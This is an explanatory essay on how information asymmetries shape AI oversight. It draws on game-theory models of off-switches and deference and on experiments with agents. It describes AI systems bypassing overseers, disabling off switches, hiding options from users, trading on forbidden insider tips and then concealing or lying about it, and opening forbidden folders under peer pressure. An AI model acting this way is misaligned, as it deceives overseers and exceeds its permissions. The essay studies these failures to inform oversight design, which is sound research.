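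Ismail supposes that all four assumptions hold. If the machine plays the textbook solution, it earns too little to be superhuman. If it moves first and stops immediately with a probability above 0.75, it earns at most 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 14 = 5, which is also too little. So it must continue at the first move at least a quarter of the time. The human sees this strategy and chooses her best response, which the machine cannot predict. The two strategies cannot be best responses to each other, because the game would then end at the first move. Ismail concludes that the human, by timing her stop to the machine's strategy, comes out ahead whether she moves first or second. The human has then outperformed a superhuman machine, which contradicts the definition of superhuman.

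Ismail claims this works with as few as six moves, because he puts people's average payoff at 0.8*m* − 0.5 in a game of *m* moves. That formula seems to count one player's turns as if they were both players' turns. The correct average is about 0.4*m* + 0.5, so his argument needs at least 12 moves.

Ismail also drops each assumption in turn. Without access, the human responds to a guess about the machine's strategy, and the guess may be wrong. Without rationality, she may choose badly even though she can see the strategy. Without strategic unpredictability, the machine might model her brain, know her choice in advance and respond to it. In each of these cases a superhuman machine is possible. If the machine isn't superhuman, the other three assumptions don't restrict it, so there is no contradiction.

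Ismail therefore recommends that policymakers control access to certain human data, so that machines cannot predict people perfectly, and give selected researchers access to research on superhuman machines, so that people can see the machines' strategies. His 2022 draft went further, calling for strict rules on digital copies of the human brain, a ban on AI access to the brain, and research that is widely or even publicly accessible. These earlier proposals do not appear in the abstract of the journal version, *Exploring the constraints on artificial general intelligence* (Ismail, 2024).

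His model contains a human and a machine but no owner. Neither the draft nor the revision discusses an owner who ignores the limits, for example by using human data that the law forbids. In King's College London's *Study examines the framework guiding development and regulation of AI* (2024), he leaves it to policymakers to decide how far such a system serves society.

### Would beating the machine protect anyone?

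Under Ismail's definition, a machine is not superhuman if a human outperforms it in even one game. A machine could lose at the centipede game and still outperform people in every negotiation and market, so the theorem only rules out calling it superhuman in this sense.

The human may not even want to beat the machine. Suppose the machine continues until its last two turns in the 12-move game and then stops with probability 0.6 at each. The human can see these probabilities but cannot foresee the random draws. Her best response is to continue at every turn if she moves first, and to stop only at her last turn if she moves second. Either way, she earns 10.28 on average. The machine averages 10.64 when it moves first and 12.64 when it moves second, so it earns more than she does even though she is rational, unpredictable and has full access to its strategy.

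This breaks the step in the proof from "the human chooses a best response" to "the human comes out ahead". The theorem still holds under the formal definition in the 2023 revision, which says that a player outperforms another if some strategy would put her ahead, whether or not she uses it. Here she could stop at her first turn and win by 2 to 1 or 4 to 1. But she would then earn only 2 or 4, instead of the 10.28 she could otherwise have earned. In a general-sum game, a person who wants to do well should often let the machine earn more than she does.

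Strategic unpredictability is also too weak to protect people. It holds whenever the machine's predictions are imperfect, but in matching pennies the human loses money once *q* exceeds 0.5, and in the sale the buyer loses most of her gain just above 0.6. A government could restrict human data enough to satisfy Ismail's assumption and still leave people exposed to machines that predict them correctly most of the time.

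Outsiders, however, do not currently have access to the machine's strategy. Foster notes that the companies behind the three commercial models in his study return only summaries of a model's reasoning, and do not disclose its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or all the settings that control how it picks its words. Having the weights would not be enough, because nobody can read a language model's strategy directly from them. For the models he could download, Foster had to estimate the strategy by running them 480 times for each version of the game and each role. When it had to answer without reasoning first, one of these models, Qwen3.8, chose an option 29 percentage points less often if the option was labelled J than if it was labelled F. An estimate made with one wording can therefore be wrong for another.

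### When it pays to be readable

The machine that randomises in the centipede game does well because the human can see its strategy. She keeps going only because she knows the machine will probably keep going too. This is the advantage of commitment, and an owner whose AI needs people's trust may want them to be able to see its strategy.

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, work this out for a woman named Alice, who has $100,000 in savings, and a company named Bobble, whose AI offers to invest them. If the AI is honest, the investment makes $50,000, which they split. If it steals, Bobble takes all $150,000. Without further information, Alice expects theft and walks out, and both get nothing. Bobble then shares code that lets Alice test a copy of the AI for $7,000 and see what it will do. The payoffs in thousands of dollars, Alice's first,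 are:

| Alice's choice | The AI is honest | The AI steals |
|---|---|---|
| Walk out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Trust without testing | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Test, then trust only an honest AI | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

If Alice always tested, Bobble would always supply an honest AI. She would then have no reason to pay for the test, but if she stopped testing, Bobble would have a reason to steal. So both must randomise. Let *d* be the probability that the AI steals. Trusting without a test earns Alice 25(1 − *d*) − 100*d*, and testing earns her 25(1 − *d*) − 7. These are equal when *d* = 0.07. Bobble always earns 25 from an honest AI, and earns 150 from a thieving one if Alice doesn't test. These are equal on average when Alice trusts without testing one time in six. On average Alice then earns 16.25 and Bobble earns 25, although she loses her savings in just over 1 percent of cases.

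Alice tests five times in six at any cost below 20, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent between stealing and not stealing. Lowering the cost of the test instead makes Bobble's AI steal less often, only 1 percent of the time at a cost of 1. But a second equilibrium remains, in which Bobble usually steals and Alice walks out without testing, so being able to read the AI makes trust possible but doesn't guarantee it.

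Being predictable can help a human in the same way if she is the one who needs to be trusted. An honest borrower gets the loan if a lender's AI can predict that she will repay, but not if it has to treat her like every other applicant.

In a zero-sum game, only the player who predicts the other can gain. A machine that could simulate the human in matching pennies would win every round. Kovařík and colleagues also describe a case in which simulation hurts both players. Two people could start a business together and earn 100 each, and one would then protect his share with a password. If his partner can simulate him, she can learn the password and take his money. He expects this and refuses the project, so both earn nothing. A limit on what she can predict about him would make both better off.

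Alice's test has another weakness if the AI uses random numbers she cannot foresee, because the test then shows her only how often the AI is honest. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar game, in which Alice gains 20 from an honest AI and loses 100 to a thieving one. Bob, Bobble's counterpart in this game, can lower the AI's honesty from 100 percent to 83.3 percent, where trusting it earns her 20 × 0.833 − 100 × 0.167 ≈ 0 on average. She then gains nothing from the test and won't pay for it, and without it she walks out, as before.

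Testing becomes useful again if Alice can also choose to trust the AI only a little, without the AI knowing which option she has chosen. Suppose limited trust earns her 10 if the AI is honest and loses her 25 if it steals. If the chance that the AI is honest falls below about 88 percent, she prefers limited trust, and Bob earns less. Bob therefore does best to keep that chance at about 88 percent, where full trust earns Alice about 6 before the cost of the test. Both sides profit if the test is cheap enough.

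All of these results depend on Alice testing the same AI that will handle her money. Kovařík and colleagues point out that the owner might give her false code or change the code afterwards. The AI must also be unable to tell the test from the real interaction, and they expect this to become harder to ensure as AI agents become more capable.

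## Does an AI that knows less serve people more safely?

The safety version of the parity rule keeps an AI as ignorant as its overseer. Whether this makes the AI safer depends on when it would let the overseer stop it, which researchers have studied with a simple game.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a robot three options. It can act immediately, which includes bypassing the human in any way, such as disabling its own off switch. It can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off. The action is worth *U* to the human, which may be negative, and switching off is worth 0. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but only she knows *U*.

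Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70 percent chance that *U* is 10 and a 30 percent chance that it is −10. Acting at once yields 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. If the robot waits, the human allows the action only when *U* is 10, which yields 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. In general, waiting yields the average of the larger of *U* and 0, which can't be less than 0 or less than the average of *U*. So with a human who always chooses correctly, the robot never does better by bypassing her, and it does worse if it thinks *U* could be positive or negative.

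If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting earns 7 − 10*e*, which beats acting at once only if *e* is below 0.3, the robot's own chance of being wrong. A robot that is 95 percent sure of its action will wait only for a human who errs less than 5 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say the car should not offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that if the human is not fully rational, an AI will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants. But designers can't simply make the AI as uncertain as possible, because in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that was more uncertain than its evidence justified deferred more readily but was less useful.

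In this game the robot has no private information, so the parity rule already holds. Overseers face a harder problem when an AI has read files or inspected places that they haven't.

### When the AI sees something the human does not

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. They still share one payoff, the human still reasons perfectly, and asking her carries no penalty. The goal is to find the pair of strategies with the highest average payoff.

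Their result in favour of the parity rule applies when the AI's observations are redundant, meaning that anyone who knew what the human sees would learn nothing more about the situation from what the AI sees. In that case, it is optimal for the AI always to wait for the human. The human needs to know at least as much as the AI, but not everything. Conversely, if the human's observations add nothing to the AI's, it is optimal for the AI never to ask her.

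The proof assumes that the human overseer draws every conclusion her observations support. The result doesn't cover an AI with the same facts but better reasoning, because the AI can work out something she misses. She is then more like the human who errs with probability *e*, and a confident AI has a reason to bypass her.

Garber and colleagues illustrate the case where each side knows something with what they call the File Deletion Game. A person asks an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI obtains code to do the job and can see whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

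| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the AI always waits, she learns nothing about the code from its question. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth +2 on average, so she agrees. She and the AI then earn an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

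They can do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking her and waits for her answer only with modern code. She answers as before, so modern code runs only on version 2.0. Their average is now (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the most they can earn without talking to each other. This means the AI bypasses her on legacy code even though it has exactly the same goals as she does.

A parity rule would stop this by hiding the code type from the AI. The AI would then have nothing to add, so it would always wait, and the pair would earn 1. But if the AI could tell her the code type, she would allow only the two good combinations, and the pair would earn (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI that can report everything it sees can always defer without loss. So in this game, telling the overseer the code type secures as much deference as the parity rule and earns the pair twice as much.

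### Withholding part of the facts

One might expect an AI to defer more with each fact that its designers take away. Garber and colleagues disprove this with an AI that fixes bugs in a programmer's code. The programmer is a novice or an expert with equal probability, and the AI doesn't know which. The code has few, some or many bugs, also with equal probability, and the programmer doesn't know how many. Letting the AI fix them is worth:

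| Programmer | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

A novice always benefits, so she agrees whenever the AI asks. An expert would lose on average, so she refuses, which is a mistake only when there are many bugs. An AI that can see the number of bugs therefore asks first when there are few or some, and fixes them without asking when there are many. This allows only the good fixes, and all of them, for an average payoff of (2 + 3 + 4 + 2)/6 = 11/6.

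Now suppose a restriction limits the AI to telling whether there are few bugs, so it can't tell some from many. It can no longer pick out the one case in which the expert is wrong to refuse, so it must bypass her for both some and many bugs, or for neither. Bypassing her for both gives her −1 in one case and +2 in the other, a net gain, so the AI does that and asks only when there are few bugs. The average payoff falls to (2 + 3 + 4 − 1 + 2)/6 = 5/3.

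If the AI is restricted further, so that it sees nothing about the bugs, the parity rule applies again. The AI always asks, the expert always refuses, and the pair earns (2 + 3 + 4)/6 = 3/2.

| What the AI sees | How often it asks | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The number of bugs | Two times in three | 11/6 ≈ 1.83 |
| Only whether there are more than a few | One time in three | 5/3 ≈ 1.67 |
| Nothing about the bugs | Always | 3/2 = 1.5 |
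| The number of bugs, which it tells the programmer | Always | 11/6 ≈ 1.83 |

The payoff falls steadily as the AI sees less, but the AI defers less often at first and then more often. A developer who removes some of an AI's private information and then measures how often it asks for approval could find that it asks less often than before.

Giving the human more information can have the same effect. In a variant of the File Deletion Game, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the AI sees whether the code is type A or type B. Running type A code is worth +1, −2 and +3 on the three versions, and running type B code is worth −5, +3 and +3. If the human sees only whether her version begins with 1 or 2, she refuses on the older versions and agrees on 2.0. The AI always asks, and the average payoff is 1. If she sees the full version number, she also agrees on 1.1, which is right for type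 B but wrong for type A. For type A, following her answers now earns a total of 1 over the three versions, whereas running the code every time would earn 2. The AI therefore runs type A without asking and asks only about type B. The average payoff rises to 4/3, but the AI defers half as often.

Letting the AI send a message can also make it defer less if it has too few messages to choose from. In another game by Garber and colleagues, the AI has three possible observations. If it can't send anything, always deferring is optimal. If it can choose between two messages, the game's probabilities can be set so that it defers arbitrarily rarely. With three messages, it can report exactly what it saw, and always deferring is optimal again.

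The researchers built these small games to prove that such effects can happen, and they ask how often similar ones arise in practice. Garber and colleagues argue that bypassing the human may go against her wishes even though it earns more for her in these games, because a payoff function may leave out some of what she wants. For example, the expert might hate to find that the AI had changed her code without permission. If the payoffs leave that out, an AI that maximises them will bypass her in cases where she would rather it asked.

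### A question that carries no warning

In these games the AI asks whenever the human's answer would be useful, because asking carries no penalty. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds one. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is failing, which the operator can't see from the floor. The grab is worth 430 on average on a sound shelf and −840 on a failing one. The operator thinks that 30 percent of such shelves are failing, so she values the grab at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would approve it. Asking her lowers the payoff by 100. The robot expects her to say yes, so it goes ahead without asking, and the stack will probably fall.

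If the robot and the operator both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator would stop it. Tong calculates that asking would then be worth 96 on average, even though the robot sees only a 50 percent chance that the operator has preferences that would make her intervene.

Taking away the robot's sensors would satisfy the parity rule without helping the operator. The robot would still go ahead on the average of 49 and the shelf would still collapse, but nobody could have warned her. An agreement about what the robot's questions mean would help. Tong also finds that the robot and operator can partly overcome the problem over repeated rounds, because the operator learns from the outcomes and from the robot's choice to ask.

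### An AI that controls what people see

An AI with private information can also influence an overseer by changing what she sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies an AI that shares the human's goals. In the paper, the AI interferes if it gives her less information than it would have by taking another action with the same practical effects. In one example, a person asks for a list of ten versions of a piece of software. Some are incompatible with the rest of her system, but only the AI knows this, and it can't send her a message. The best thing it can do is hide the incompatible versions from the list, so that she picks one that works.

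Emmons and colleagues prove that an AI without private information never needs to hide information from the human, provided that the human also plays optimally. They define "no private information" to mean that anyone could work out what the AI sees from what the human sees, so this is a second result in favour of the parity rule. They also simulated a choice among five products, where the human sees one attribute of each product and the AI sees the other attribute for some of them. When the AI saw nothing extra, hiding products always lowered the payoff. As the AI saw more, the best number of products to hide rose, until hiding removed too much of the human's information.

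The need to interfere also disappears if the AI can tell the human everything without any drawback. The researchers doubt this is often realistic, since people need time to read messages and may misunderstand them.

Two other reasons for interference survive the parity rule. One is human error. In the model of error that Emmons and colleagues use, people choose wrongly more often when the difference between the options is small. Suppose one option is worth nothing and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual gives the exact value, while a short summary only identifies the better option. Someone with the summary always thinks she is choosing between 0 and an average of 4. At one of the error rates they use, she gets about 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so an AI that wants the best for her would give her the summary.

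The other reason is to learn her preferences. An AI that will later choose a computer for someone can find out what she likes by misrepresenting her options now. In the researchers' example, she picks between two similar machines, and the AI makes one look like a different type so that her pick reveals which type she prefers. It can do this even if it knows nothing that she doesn't. Putting an AI under the parity rule therefore doesn't guarantee that its reports to its overseer are complete.

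### What a shared payoff leaves out

All the games so far in this section give the AI and the human the same payoff, so they don't cover a hostile AI, or one that serves an owner whose interests conflict with the human's. If the AI in the File Deletion Game instead earned 1 every time any code ran, it would run all code without asking, and the human would earn (3 − 5 − 1 + 5)/4 = 0.5 on average. Hiding the code type from the AI would change nothing, because its payoff doesn't depend on the code type. An overseer can rely on the parity rule to make an AI defer only if the AI wants what she wants.

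*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) starts from the game of Garber and colleagues but changes the AI's payoffs instead of its knowledge. It claims that a small set of utility functions is enough to guarantee corrigibility, meaning that an AI lets people correct it or turn it off. The method includes a test of whether the off switch still works. The guarantee holds only if the AI has those utilities, so the problem shifts from what an AI knows to whether developers can train it to have them.

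### Advice that an attacker can also use

Even an AI that is entirely on one person's side can harm her if somebody else uses its advice or reacts to it. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) study games with a defender, an attacker and an AI adviser in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*. In their main model, the attacker's gain is exactly the defender's loss. The AI can solve problems too hard for either of them, but it doesn't know which of them it is talking to, so anything it tells one it also tells the other.

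A small example shows why this is a problem. A guard can protect one of two rooms each night, and the rooms hold goods worth 3 and 1. A thief picks one room and takes the goods if it is unguarded. The guard's best plan is to protect the richer room with probability ¾ each night. The thief then expects 3 × ¼ = 0.75 from the richer room and 1 × ¾ = 0.75 from the poorer one, so the guard loses an average of 0.75 a night whichever room he tries. Anyone who knows this plan can see that both rooms are worth trying. The thief then needs to solve only one equation to find his own best plan, which is to try the richer room with probability ¼.

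With two rooms, the thief could have worked this out alone. Mattsson and colleagues prove that the same step works in very large games, where finding a plan from scratch may take too much calculation for either side. Once someone has the defender's best plan, finding the attacker's requires only solving a set of linear equations. They conclude that an AI can't do all three of the following:

- give defenders enough information to find their best plan in every game;
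- leave attackers unable to find theirs in at least one game;
- give everyone the same advice because it can't tell them apart.

The theorem assumes that the attacker can calculate at least as well as the defender and can solve such equations. It matters for advice only if finding a plan from scratch is fundamentally harder than solving such equations, which computer scientists conjecture but have not proved. Otherwise, attackers in this model can find their best plan without an AI, so its advice makes no difference to them.

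A guard who follows the advice loses at most 0.75 a night, so she is no worse off if the thief hears it too. The harm falls on people who didn't ask for advice. For example, a guard who always stands at the richer room loses nothing to a thief who always tries that room, but she loses 0.75 a night once the thief has heard the advice.

The theorem is also about full help, and an AI might look for advice that is less complete but safer to give. Mattsson and colleagues explore this in a second model, where only the AI knows which of two places holds a treasure. Each player picks one place to search. A player who finds the treasure alone gets 1, and otherwise they get ½ each. Without advice, each averages ½. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, she always picks the right place. The attacker picks the wrong one half the time, so she averages ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾. If the AI tells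 both, they both go to the right place and she gets ½ again. In this game, no public advice can help her.

In another game, an AI that both players hear can help the defender, as long as it leaves something out. There are four equally likely situations. In two of them, the result depends only on which of two moves the defender chooses, and in the other two, only on the attacker's move. The right move wins 1 for the player who makes it, and the wrong move gives 1 to the opponent. If the AI says nothing or announces every situation, the defender averages ½. If it announces only the two situations that depend on her, she wins those, and the attacker has to guess in the others. She then averages ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾, the same as with private advice in the treasure game.

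This works only because the AI knows more than either player and can tell whom each fact would help. A parity rule would take that ability away. In real situations it is usually harder to tell whom a fact would help, and the researchers cite a proof that finding the best public announcement for a defender is computationally hard even in a restricted class of security games.

They also consider letting the AI find out whom it is advising. A developer can vet its users, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done by giving approved organisations first access to some models, or the AI can ask questions that a genuine defender would find easier to answer. But an attacker may imitate a defender if the advice is valuable enough. These remedies also require the AI or its developer to learn more about people, possibly including their past behaviour and intentions, which conflicts with privacy and with the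 fairness version of the parity rule.

### When a well-informed friend makes things worse

A person making a decision alone never loses by having more information, because she can ignore it. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that information can have negative value in a game, because other players may act differently if they know that someone has it. Emmons and colleagues note that this can't happen when players share a payoff and play optimally, but that when players have competing interests, facts that become common knowledge can leave all of them worse off.

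Mattsson and colleagues give an example with private advice. A defender can guess which of two equally likely situations she is in or decline to guess, while the attacker chooses between two moves, left and right. A wrong guess costs her 10. The other payoffs, with the defender's first, are:

| | Attacker goes left | Attacker goes right |
|---|---|---|
| She guesses correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| She declines to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

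Without help, guessing is too risky, so she declines. The attacker does best against that by going right, and she gets 3. If an AI that knows the situation can tell her privately, it always will, because guessing correctly always earns her 1 more than declining. The attacker knows this and goes left, and she gets 2. The AI's advice was accurate and she was right to follow it, but she would have been better off if the attacker had known that she had no such adviser.

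The loss can be much larger. In another game, a defender is strong or weak with equal probability. An attacker who doesn't know which chooses a major attack, a minor one or none, with these payoffs:

| Defender | Major attack | Minor attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0, −2 | 2, 1 | 3, 2 |
| Weak | −10, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without an AI, the attacker gets ½ × (−2) + ½ × 3 = 0.5 on average from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor attack and 1 from not attacking. He chooses the minor attack, and the defender gets 2 whether she is strong or weak.

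Suppose she has an AI that knows whether she is strong or weak, can prove it publicly, and wants the best for her. If she is strong, the AI publishes the proof, because the attacker then stays away and she gets 3 instead of 2. The attacker expects this, so if the AI publishes nothing, he concludes that she is weak and launches a major attack. The AI can't prevent this, because proving that she is weak would bring the same attack. With the AI, she gets 3 if strong and −10 if weak, an average of −3.5.

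The AI causes this loss without doing anything against her interests. Before anyone knows whether she is strong or weak, she would like it to promise to always stay silent, which would restore her average of 2. But once it knows she is strong, it would serve her better by speaking, so the attacker has no reason to believe the promise. Mattsson and colleagues note that the outcome without the AI would return if the AI could make a binding commitment to silence in advance.

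An information restriction could do this binding, although they don't discuss it in those terms. An AI that never learns how strong the defender is can't publish proof of it, so the attacker can't infer anything from its silence. But the parity rule may not be strict enough. The defender probably knows her own strength, so an AI that knows as much as she does would know it too. The attacker would also have to believe in the restriction. If he suspects that the AI has the information, he will take its silence as a sign that the defender is weak.

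### Who should know what

A company that uses an AI to look for weaknesses in its own network faces both kinds of problem at once. If the AI and the company's security chief want the same thing, the results of Garber and colleagues suggest that the AI should report everything it finds to her and wait for her decision. Hiding half of the network's records from the AI might lead it to change more of the network without asking. Publishing a list of weaknesses would help attackers as well as defenders, and if the AI published only clean results, attackers would infer from its silence that it had found something. The company therefore wants its security chief to know as much as the AI does, and wants attackers to know that the AI never publishes its results.

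A parity rule limits only what the AI knows, but most of the harm in these games depends on whom the AI tells and what others expect it to tell. Withholding facts from the AI makes sense in two situations. One is when the overseer can't absorb what the AI would report, perhaps because there is too much of it. Parity then makes the AI defer but lowers the payoff, for example from 7/4 to 1 in the File Deletion Game. The other is when outsiders won't believe that an AI with something to reveal will keep quiet. In both situations a partial limit may be worse than none, because an AI with some of the facts may defer less than one with all of them, and an attacker who suspects that the AI knows anything will draw conclusions from its silence.

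## Will the AI itself keep to what it is allowed to know?

In the previous section's games, an information restriction always holds once somebody has set it. In practice, this depends on the kind of restriction. The owner of the selling AI can leave the buyer's file where the AI can open it and instruct the AI not to. This works only if the AI follows the instruction every time. Or the owner can keep the file off every computer the AI can reach, which works whether or not the AI would follow an instruction.

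A capable agent may get past the password on a file. An access limit is stronger when nobody ever collected the information, because there is no file to open, though the agent may still guess some of it from the buyer's messages.

An owner can't replace every instruction with an access limit. For example, an AI that handles complaints needs the buyer's purchase history, and if the same AI later quotes her a price, only an instruction keeps that history out of the price. A rule against using information is also harder to enforce than a rule against opening it, because a computer can log every file that an AI opens, but a price of 100 looks the same whether the AI took it from her history or from a general price list.

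### Why training for results works against an instruction

Developers train AI agents partly by scoring their attempts at many tasks and making the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score measures only success, and opening a forbidden file makes success more likely, training favours opening it.

In the sale, an AI that follows the rule earns its owner 60 on average, and one that reads the file earns 80. Suppose the developer trains the AI on profit, checks a share *d* of the sales and deducts a penalty *c* for each breach he finds. Breaking the rule still scores better on average whenever

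20 > *d* × *c*.

If he checks one sale in ten, the penalty must exceed 200, more than three times the profit from an ordinary sale. If he can't recognise a breach at all, as may happen with a rule such as "do not use this", no penalty is large enough. Penalties can also encourage hidden breaches, because an AI can avoid them either by obeying the rule or by breaking it in ways the checks miss.

An AI has the strongest incentive to break its limits when it can't do the task without the forbidden information. An honest report that it is stuck then scores no better than any other failure, unless the developer rewards such reports. In Scientific American, Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, traces recent cases of agents exceeding their instructions to specification gaming, an older problem in machine learning in which a system finds a way to score well that its designers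 did not intend.

We can infer the direction of this influence from the argument, but not its strength. Developers also train models to follow instructions and to be honest, and only experiments can show which influence is stronger in a given model.

### The trader with a forbidden tip

In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer and two colleagues had GPT-4 play an investment manager in a simulated firm. It received a tip from an insider, traded on it, and left the tip out when it reported the trade to its manager, although nobody had told it to lie. How often it traded depended heavily on its instructions, which ranged from encouraging profit to strongly discouraging such trades. The test concerns a "do not use" rule, since the model already had the tip and could comply only by ignoring it.

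Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, repeated the test on seven models that anyone can download, from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. The trader had private information about a coming merger, but there was also a public recommendation to hold its shares, so it could do its job without breaking the rule. The researchers combined four sets of instructions, from "ethical" to "ruthless", with five kinds of pressure, and ran each combination 100 times per model. This gave 14,000 runs with a single agent and another 14,000 with teams of three, in which one agent gathered information, one recommended a strategy, and one decided and wrote the report.

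| | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% of runs | 68.2% of runs |
| Hid or misrepresented this in the report | 90.8% of those trades | 91.4% of those trades |
| Kept up the deception when questioned | 96.5% of those reports | 99.8% of those reports |
| Did all three | 31.0% of runs | 62.2% of runs |

Teams broke the rule almost twice as often as single agents, but both nearly always hid it afterward. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers divided the work, because the first agent's role included passing on both public and relevant private information. Pressure also affected how often the models broke the rule. Under what Onyame and colleagues call existential pressure, teams traded on the tip in 95.6 percent of runs and single agents in 41.5 percent. Even with ethical instructions, teams under this pressure traded and kept up the deception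 in 80 percent of runs.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are far behind the leading ones. Another AI model judged whether each report was deceptive. There is also a dispute about what such tests measure. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) argues that the 2023 test doesn't show that GPT-4 had any intention of its own to deceive, because the researchers supplied the role, the goal and the pressure, and the model continued the story. He imagines a machine that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on a tip and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it would trade and deny it without having any aim.

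That machine would hide only half of its trades, while the models tested by Onyame and colleagues hid about nine in ten. Shkolnikov anticipates this objection and argues that a biased coin would still have no intentions. He proposes a better test, which compares how strongly a model favours denying a trade it made with how strongly it favours admitting to a trade it didn't make. Only the first lie protects its gains. In his own experiments on two families of models, some deceptive-looking behaviour had no deceptive mechanism behind it, but in other cases the recipient's knowledge affected how much the model favoured a deceptive answer.

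The other party to the trade loses the same amount whether the AI intended to deceive or was playing a part. The dispute matters more to the AI's owner, who has to decide how to prevent the next breach. If the role and the pressure cause the behaviour, the owner can change them, although the results under ethical instructions suggest that better wording alone may not be enough.

Training helped more than changes in wording. Onyame and colleagues trained the models on general examples of honest answers, none of them about trading. Teams then used the tip in 37 percent of runs instead of 68 percent. In a second stage, each model wrote its own answers and was trained to choose each next word more as a small model already trained for honesty would. Deception survived questioning in 15 percent of team runs, down from 62 percent before any training, and in 6 percent of single-agent runs, down from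 31 percent. The models lost little ability on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge. But in one team setting with a high risk of detection, the smallest Llama model used the tip in 20 percent of runs after the second stage, up from 15 percent before it.

### A folder that the agent needed

Laurmaa, in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, describes how researchers at the security company Check Point tested a "do not open" rule in 2026. They placed an agent running on an unnamed leading model in a simulated finance team. Its instructions barred it from one folder, but it needed a file from that folder to write its report. To obey, it had to say it was blocked and ask for help. Before each step, it read messages that the researchers had written in advance for its ten teammates.

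The researchers adjusted the scenario until the agent broke the rule about half the time, so that it could move in either direction. The baseline rates of 33 and 44 percent therefore say almost nothing about how often agents open forbidden folders in ordinary work. The changes from the baseline are more informative:

| What the teammates did | Agent opened the folder | Baseline in the same series |
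|---|---|---|
| Argued that a brief look cost less than the blocked work | 9% | 33% |
| Insisted that the restriction no longer applied | 11% | 33% |
| Asked for a favour in return for earlier help | 17% | 33% |
| One agreed to the rule, then reported breaking it | 48% | 33% |
| Four did so | 74% | 44% |
| Eight did so | 98% | 44% |

Arguments made the agent stricter, and it told one teammate that the rule was "categorical". But when teammates who had accepted the rule reported breaking it, without asking the agent to do anything, it usually broke the rule too. Laurmaa suggests that a change of mind may look like new information to the agent, while open pressure is easier to recognise. In a further test, messages from agents that really had broken the rule influenced the agent as much as the scripted ones. One breach in a group of agents could therefore lead to others.

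The agent's explanations did not help trace the cause. In more than 400 breaches that followed a teammate's change of mind, it never cited a teammate as the reason, and in about nine cases in ten it gave no reason. An owner who asks an AI why it opened a file may therefore learn little.

Check Point sells software that blocks such actions from outside the model, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that instructions fail. Its advice still follows from the experiment. If the finance agent had lacked permission to open the folder, it could not have read the file, whatever its teammates wrote.

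### Information with a proper use

An AI often needs confidential information for one purpose but must not use it for another. Researchers often test whether an AI respects this limit using the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient expects a doctor to see but not a bank's loan officer.

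*AgentCIScope* (2026) found that agents are much better at guarding explicit identifiers, such as credit card numbers, than details that depend on context, such as a person's preferences. A card number is easy to recognise, and nearly everyone treats it as secret. A buyer's remark that her old machine broke this morning has no recognisable format, and whether it is sensitive depends on who hears it. The fact that costs the buyer her 20, how much she would pay, is also the kind that agents protect less well.

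How much an AI leaks also depends on who receives the message. In *CI-Work* (2026), agents handled simulated workplace tasks that mixed facts they had to pass on with facts they had to hold back. They leaked significantly more to superiors than to subordinates, and generally less to outsiders than to people in the same company. This is bad for a buyer who tells an AI something in confidence, because the person she most needs to keep it from is the AI's owner, who ranks above the AI.

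Most of these tests count what an agent reveals. But a parity rule limits what the AI knows, so an AI breaks it by reading the buyer's file even if it never mentions the contents. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) separately measures how often agents collect information outside the scope of their task and how often they disclose it when questioned. In 44 of its cases, the data itself carried a label such as "confidential". Two small Llama models collected and disclosed less in those cases, which fits with their also refusing more often. With only 44 cases, each one moves the rate by more than two percentage points.

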